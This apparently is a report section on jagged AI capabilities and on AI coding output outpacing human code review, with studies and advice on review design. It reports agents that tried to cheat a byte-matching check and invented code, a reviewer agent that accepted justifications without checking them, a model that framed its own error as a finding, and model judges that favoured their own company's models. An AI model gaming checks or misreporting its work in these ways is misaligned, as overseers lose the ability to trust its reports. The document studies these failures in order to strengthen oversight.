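Mollick replies in One Useful Thing that while the gaps remain, one weakness can hold up a task that an AI otherwise does brilliantly, because a system works only as well as its worst part. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and a model can do nine hours' worth almost instantly. The job now takes one hour, and further improvement on the first nine makes no difference. If a later model can do the remaining part too, the job takes minutes. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for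 a single problem that holds back a whole system, and expects AI companies to concentrate on such problems. Progress in many kinds of work would therefore appear to stall and then jump.

His example is making slides. For over a year, models had been able to summarize a book well enough for a slide deck, but they had to lay out each slide by writing computer code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image model, Nano Banana Pro, that could draw a whole slide with readable text, and its NotebookLM program began producing slides in almost any style.

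A team that agrees with Mollick should find the one step that keeps its product from working without people, have people do that step for now, and keep a set of test cases for it. When a new model passes them, the team can hand the step over immediately, while a competitor that watches only general benchmarks may miss the change. The team also needs to know whether model ability is what holds the product back, because a new model won't remove a bottleneck that has another cause. Mollick points out that faster drug discovery still has to wait for clinical trials, since recruiting and monitoring patients takes time.

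Toner uses the shop as an example in her talk, and all four of the lasting sources of unevenness she lists affected it. It was hard to check whether a decision was good, because profit arrives weeks later and depends on many other things. Some of the knowledge the agent needed was scattered among colleagues, so it could not tell whether a department had really voted. Toner's example of scattered knowledge is a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University and has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception.

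A scientist who uses a model for research doesn't want to trick it, but Anthropic's employees tried to trick the shop agent from the first day. The agent also needed Andon Labs to do the physical work. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she argues that the order in which AI gains abilities will matter a great deal, and that people working with AI may do better than either alone for quite a long time.

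This view predicts that the same model will succeed in one setting and fail in another, even when the work looks similar. An agent that orders warehouse stock from fixed suppliers might do well years before one that haggles with the public. A product team can use Toner's list to choose an agent's first job, and sometimes to change the job to suit the agent. Claudius would have been much harder to cheat if it had taken orders through a fixed-price form and never negotiated, but it would also have lost some of the special orders that customers liked.

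A more basic worry is that models learn too narrowly. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel told the OpenAI co-founder that models seem smarter than their effect on the economy suggests. Sutskever answered that they generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. Like Karpathy, he suspects that companies train with benchmarks in mind. If so, a falling jaggedness index on famous tests may be weak evidence about other work.

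Mitchell shares this worry. In The Yale Review she describes a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. She also objects to forecasts that treat a job as a list of separate tasks, because most jobs require people to see how the tasks affect one another and to adapt when something changes. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and advised against training more of them, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

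Sutskever and Mitchell differ on the remedy. Sutskever believes better learning is possible because people manage it, though he allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. Mitchell stresses that people learn by acting in the world with a body and goals of their own, which training on text does not reproduce. A new training method could close many gaps at once if Sutskever is right, but the gaps will probably persist through many new models if Mitchell is.

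The evidence on generalization is mixed. Yin and colleagues got larger gains in mathematics from training on chat than strictly narrow learning would produce. Claudius improved without any training as a shopkeeper, although an unknown part of the improvement came from its new scaffold. Scores on the vending simulation are harder to interpret, because the simulation is now well known and developers may train on similar tasks. A team worried about narrow generalization should treat every extension of a product as a new product. An agent that sells snacks reliably would need new test cases before it sold T-shirts, and more before it negotiated over onions.

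## AI coding tools and the limits of human review

Many of the shop agent's worst decisions were hard to reverse, and their effect on profit took weeks to appear. Both problems are easier for programmers. They can run a model's code within seconds and check it with tests, small programs that give the code a known input and compare its output with the correct one. A version-control system also records each set of changes as a commit, which programmers can later undo, or revert. Finished work usually goes into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read before merging it into the main code. Users get the merged changes in a numbered release.

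A wrong attempt at a coding task often wastes only computing time, so coding suits a model whose mistakes are hard to predict. Models are also trained heavily on code, because a program can grade it.

### Old games with an answer key

In 2026 hobbyists used AI agents to rebuild the source code of old video games. Studios write games in source code but sell them as machine code, which people mostly can't read. Decompilation reconstructs source code from the machine code so that people can run a game on new computers, modify it or recover lost code. The strictest kind, matching decompilation, requires source code that compiles with the original tools into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file.

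Volunteers used to spend hours adjusting a single function until it matched the original code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that an AI agent can compare its attempt with the original and try again for hours, without anyone grading the work. Many of the recent successes built on five or six years of volunteers' work, so AI was often finishing a project that people had started.

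In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes what happened without such a comparison. In the first month, three agents rebuilt a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, and the steady progress convinced the team that the code was good. But the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. They had also replaced simple reads from memory with a far slower lookup.

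The reviewing agent missed much of this because nobody had defined "correct". The team also wanted to modernize the game, so some differences from the original were legitimate. When a worker agent left a comment justifying a difference, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original.

The team then postponed the modernization and added an automatic check of each function against the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 from 2009 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them. A function that doesn't match may still work correctly, since different machine code can do the same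 job, but the team needs another way to test it.

The speed harmed the hobby itself. In October, decomp.dev, a site where volunteers followed each other's projects, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its administrator, who wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several people years to rebuild. The site showed what percentage of each game was complete to motivate volunteers, and the administrator complained that people were now spending tokens just to raise the number. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still rebuilding.

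Most products have no finished original to check new code against. Their tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a colleague usually has to read each code change as well.

### Twice as many changes to read

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

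To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first, and by about 46% as developers used the tools more. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether AI caused it. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older repositories is uncertain.

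The company had unlimited AI tools, and its number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
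| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, so people did not review less in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Review became thinner at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests without detectable AI use, so the surge in new code seems to have reduced the attention that all code gets.

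Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. This can leave more time for the difficult parts, but if the AI misses a risky change, the reviewer may never look at it.

### What a revert rate misses

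The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly at the company He and colleagues studied. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. In Heumann's first month, the revert rate would probably have been very low because the team believed the code was right.

Programmers also fix many faults with a new change instead of reverting the old one. With AI use at its heavier April 2026 level, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no records of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a fix in the same repository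 than a new feature. This evidence is reassuring but rough, since a colleague may have made the fix, or the fault may have surfaced months later.

Other damage never leads to a revert, such as working code that is so tangled that every later change takes longer, or a security hole that nobody has found yet. A stable revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100 has to revert 62 of them instead of 20.

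### From more code to more releases

Turning a merged pull request into a product that people use takes more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains from AI coding tools extend towards finished products, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group.

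The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. Commits rose by 40% with the first, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
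| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI has not sped up, the same kind of bottleneck that Mollick describes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, the ratio of the two would shift by only about 2.5%, because extra code is a poor substitute for the people who have to handle it.

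A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Assume that coding is 40% of the effort behind a release, and treat 180% more commits as coding 2.8 times as fast:

overall speed = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2.8) = 1 / 0.743 ≈ 1.35

The whole release is then about 1.35 times as fast. The 40% is an assumption, so the result's closeness to the measured 1.3 doesn't confirm it. Even instant coding would make the release only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. Halving the time for everything else, with coding still at 2.8 times, would make it 2.26 times as fast. But if review makes up 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points and takes 50% longer because there is more code to read, the overall speedup falls to 1.19 times.

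The two studies are compatible because He et al. counted pull requests, and most of the drop that Demirer et al. found comes after that stage. A company can therefore double its pull requests, keep its revert rate steady and still release little more than before. He et al. did not count releases, so it is unknown whether this happened at the company they studied.

Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a team that publishes an update every month will probably keep that schedule and put more in each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of those apps in their first three months had not. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Both studies are observational, and developers who choose AI tools may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't remove.

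### Models as their own reviewers

The research group Epoch AI has tried models on its staff's work, and the results give reason for caution about letting a model check its own output to save time when human review is the slow step.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the requirements they would apply to an employee, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) point out that this is still a failure, because a person would have had to find and fix the remaining problems in every task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

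In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Asking GPT-6 Astra to review the report might not have helped, since the report was consistent with its misunderstanding of the missing answers.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The test used a few tasks from one demanding employer, so the results are weak evidence about other offices.

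A model may also be a biased judge. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. A product that lets a model judge its own drafts risks a similar bias.

Suppose an editor revises 100 reports that a model wrote, improving 90 and making 10 worse, and the product uses the model to decide whether to accept each revision. If the model rejects 80% of the bad revisions but also 40% of the good ones, it prevents 8 mistakes and loses 36 improvements. A product that has a model keep revising until it rates its own work good enough has a similar problem, because the model may stop too soon.

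A model can still usefully test its own code if the test result decides whether the code passes and the model cannot edit the test. The second condition matters because agents can try to cheat their check, as Heumann's did. A separate model reviewing the work should get the requirements and the change, but not the first model's explanation of why the change is fine. People should still make the final choice between a model's version and a colleague's, at least until the team has tested the model judge on pairs where the team already knows which version is better.

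### Choosing work for a model

A team can start by asking how easily it can check the output. The best check is an exact comparison with a known result, followed by tests that someone other than the model wrote. If an expert needs as long to check the work as to do it, the model saves little time, however quickly it produces a draft. The check must also measure what the team cares about. Progress percentages and counts of merged changes don't do this.

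The next step is to estimate the cost of an error, including errors that the check will miss. That estimate and the cost of a review determine the highest error rate at which skipping review makes sense, as in the document-extraction example. A wrong color on an internal page may waste a minute of someone's time, while a wrong tax calculation may affect every customer.

Then the team should ask whether it can undo the error and how soon anyone would notice it. Reverting a commit restores the code but not the customer records that the faulty version deleted. A backup or a trial on a copy of the data can sometimes make an irreversible task reversible.

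For a software company, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Cheap check | Harm from an error | Can the team undo it? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a function from an old program | Exact comparison | Low | Yes | Agents work unattended |
| Fix a bug that a test reproduces | The test, plus a short reading | Moderate | Usually | Agent writes, one person reviews |
| Change how the company stores customer records | Trial on a copy | High | Only with a backup | Agent drafts, a person approves and runs it |
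| Choose the structure of a new product | None for months | High | With difficulty | People decide, a model suggests options |

Finally, reviewers need enough time for the changes that still require human review. Suppose five reviewers have six hours a week each, and a careful review takes half an hour. They can review 60 changes a week. If agents produce 150, each change gets 12 minutes, and reviewers will be tempted to approve without comment. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. If 60 of the 150 are easy to test, easy to revert and would do little harm if faulty, automatic checks can approve them, and the reviewers can read another 60 properly. The agents should not produce the last 30 until someone has time to read them. The reviewers should also read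 a random sample of the changes that skipped review, and resume human review of any type of change in which they find faults that the tests missed.
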